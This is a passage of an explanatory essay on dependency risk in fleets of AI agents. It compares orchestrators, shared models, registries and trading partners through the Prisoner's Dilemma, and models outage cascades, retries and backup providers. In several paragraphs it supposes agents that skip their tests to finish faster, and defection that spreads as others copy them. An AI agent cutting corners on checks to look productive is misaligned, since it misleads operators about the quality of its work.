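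But the first outage could also have caused the others, if that chatbot's users moved to the other two and overloaded them. The start times would help tell these explanations apart, since a common cause should hit all three at nearly the same time, while overload would follow the first failure after a delay. The newsletter's account alone doesn't establish that the shared cloud was at fault.

### Four dependencies compared

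A component can be central to a fleet without having the properties that make a leader important in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table compares four kinds of dependency. A registry here is a shared directory from which agents get software packages or find other agents.

| | Do others copy it? | Does its failure change incentives? | Can dependents switch? | Can it misbehave while running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
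| **Orchestrator** | Rarely; workers follow its instructions | Not if it crashes; possibly if it starts rewarding careless work | Only if the operator has a standby | Yes, by giving false information or bad instructions |
| **Shared model** | No; agents run on it | Not in an outage; an update may change how agents respond to incentives | Yes, if another model works with their prompts and tools | Yes, by making the same error in many agents |
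| **Shared tool or registry** | No | Usually not, unless it ranks or pays agents | Often difficult, though a local copy helps | Yes, by returning wrong, outdated or malicious entries |
| **Trusted trading partner** | Possibly, if others can see that it does well | Yes; cooperating with it stops paying | Usually, if other partners have time for them | Yes, by taking work and giving none in return |

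The game's full prediction applies only to the trading partner. If it starts to defect, its partners lose by cooperating with it, and some may copy it if they can see that it now earns more. Whether a cascade follows depends on the copying rule, how quickly partners can leave, and whether the exploited agents have a more successful cooperator to copy.

The game is relevant to the orchestrator if the orchestrator's decisions determine which agents do well. For example, it might start assigning the most valuable tasks to the agents that finish fastest, including those that skip their tests. Careful agents would then have a reason to cut corners, and others might copy the ones that do. If the orchestrator only crashes, switching to a standby solves the problem.

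A shared tool or registry fits the game least well. A broken registry stops agents from finding packages, and a corrupted one gives them bad packages, but both can happen in a fleet where every agent cooperates. Local copies and checks on what the registry returns help protect against these failures. If the registry also ranks agents, the ranking can affect which agents others copy, and a fault in it could make a defector look successful.

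Recovery can be easier in a fleet that shares one model than in the game, where cooperation returns after a collapse only if some cooperators survive or new ones appear. If an update makes every agent in the fleet defect, the operator could restore cooperation in all of them at once by going back to the previous version, if the provider still offers it.

If a fleet runs on two models and an update to one makes half the agents skip their tests, the other half still cooperates, so the initial shock is smaller than with a single model. But the defectors can then exploit the agents that still test their work. If the operator copies whichever agents complete the most tasks, defection may spread to the second half as well. Using two models therefore limits the common-cause failure but can start the kind of contest between cooperators and defectors that the game describes.

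### When everyone moves to the same backup

Switching can turn one provider's outage into another's. Suppose providers A, B and C handle the following traffic, in thousands of requests per minute.

| Provider | Capacity | Normal load | If A fails and everyone moves to B | If A's users split between B and C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 70 | 110 | 94 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 30 | 46 |

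B and C together have enough spare capacity for all of A's users. But if all those users choose B, it receives 10,000 requests a minute more than it can handle. The resulting failures also affect B's original customers, who never depended on A.

Retries make this worse. Suppose B still completes 100,000 requests per minute and every failed request comes back a minute later. B then receives 110,000 requests in the first minute, 120,000 in the second and 200,000 in the tenth, when half of them fail, although B started only 10,000 short. If B's users then gave up and moved to C, C would receive new requests amounting to more than twice its total capacity.

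Unlike the original outage, this second wave is a cascade, because one provider's failure causes the next. But it spreads through load, so it doesn't require any agent to copy a strategy or earn more by defecting. Being able to leave a bad partner often protects cooperators in the game, but here it spreads the failure, because everyone leaves at once and moves to the same provider.

The June withdrawal doesn't provide clear evidence of a second wave. Claude Opus 4.8, a natural substitute for Fable 5, had problems soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 42 minutes of elevated errors on 17 June, and Anthropic reported two more incidents, one later that day and one on 19 June. None of the three reports gives a cause.

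However, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes a similar 43-minute incident on 6 June, before Fable 5 was publicly released. A rush of users would also probably have caused trouble within hours of the withdrawal, not five days later. And since Fable 5 had been available for only three days, Opus 4.8 may have regained much of the traffic it had handled the week before. Withdrawing a model after a year could send far more new traffic to its substitutes.

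Operators can make a second wave less likely by spreading their agents over several alternatives, waiting a random time before switching and increasing the delay between retries. They can also pause less urgent work. If A's customers postponed a quarter of their requests in the example, B would receive the 100,000 it can handle. Reserved capacity at the backup provider protects the customer that pays for it, but a general promise of access may help little when many other customers need the same capacity.

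### What a second model or provider is worth

Suppose a provider is unavailable 1% of the time, or about seven hours a month. With a second, equally reliable provider whose outages are unrelated, both would be down only 0.01% of the time, a hundredfold reduction. But if both run on the same cloud, and that cloud causes 0.2 percentage points of each one's downtime, both are down about 0.21% of the time, which is only about a fivefold reduction.

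The backup can still be a good investment. If an hour without agents costs the operator $2,000, the backup saves about $11,500 a month, as long as switching is immediate and it can take the full load. The operator can compare this figure with the cost of reserving capacity and keeping a second set of prompts and tools working. A team whose work can wait a few hours may decide the backup isn't worth the money.

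Another model from the same provider is cheaper to maintain and helps with some failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that providers keep several model families with different failure modes. Having another model available was enough for Copilot users in June and July, but it wouldn't help if the provider's whole platform went down.

Using several models makes a fleet more reliable only if one can do another's work. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) reports a survey by F5, an application delivery and security company, in which organisations used seven models on average and 52% chained or orchestrated several. These models may not be backups for one another. If a workflow needs all seven, and each is independently available 99% of the time, the workflow is available only 93% of the time.

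Model diversity helps less against errors than against outages, because an operator usually can't tell which model is right. In Chen's tests with 15 models on a mix of benchmarks, the best single model answered 92.3% of questions correctly. A perfect selector, which picked a correct answer whenever any model had one, would have reached 96.7%. Chen's best automatic selector achieved only about 9% of that gain, and even that could have been luck. Another selector, itself a language model, chose the best single model every time.

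Diversity should therefore be most useful where agents can check answers easily. In the code-base fleet, a second model can write tests for the first one's changes, and a failed test is a reason to investigate even if nobody knows which model is wrong. Chen also found that when quality was similar, a group of models with less correlated errors did better than one model answering repeatedly. Replacing some agents with a much weaker model for variety could do more harm than good.

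A backup also has to work under real conditions. A different model may interpret instructions differently, use tools less reliably or come with different terms. For instance, GitHub notes that Fable 5 requires data retention, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, so an operator that can't allow data retention couldn't use it as a backup. Sending a tenth of routine work to the backup would reveal such problems before an outage.

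Nagaraj and Lee argue that only limiting dependence on a single model in advance, not monitoring, can remove the shared part of the risk. Their argument is most convincing for irreversible actions, such as an unrecoverable payment, because their proof assumes that review can't stop such an action in time. The argument matters less for an outage that ends after four hours. They describe their numbers as illustrative, so the model doesn't show how much diversity is worthwhile.

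Their model also predicts that companies will spend too little on prevention, because each pays the full cost while others share the benefit. The second wave creates a similar problem, because an operator that pauses its less urgent agents leaves capacity for everyone else but loses output itself. An operator can require such pauses within its own fleet. Across many companies, no single organisation has that control, as Reid and colleagues point out for multi-agent risks in general, so limits on switching would need shared rules or a provider that rations its capacity.
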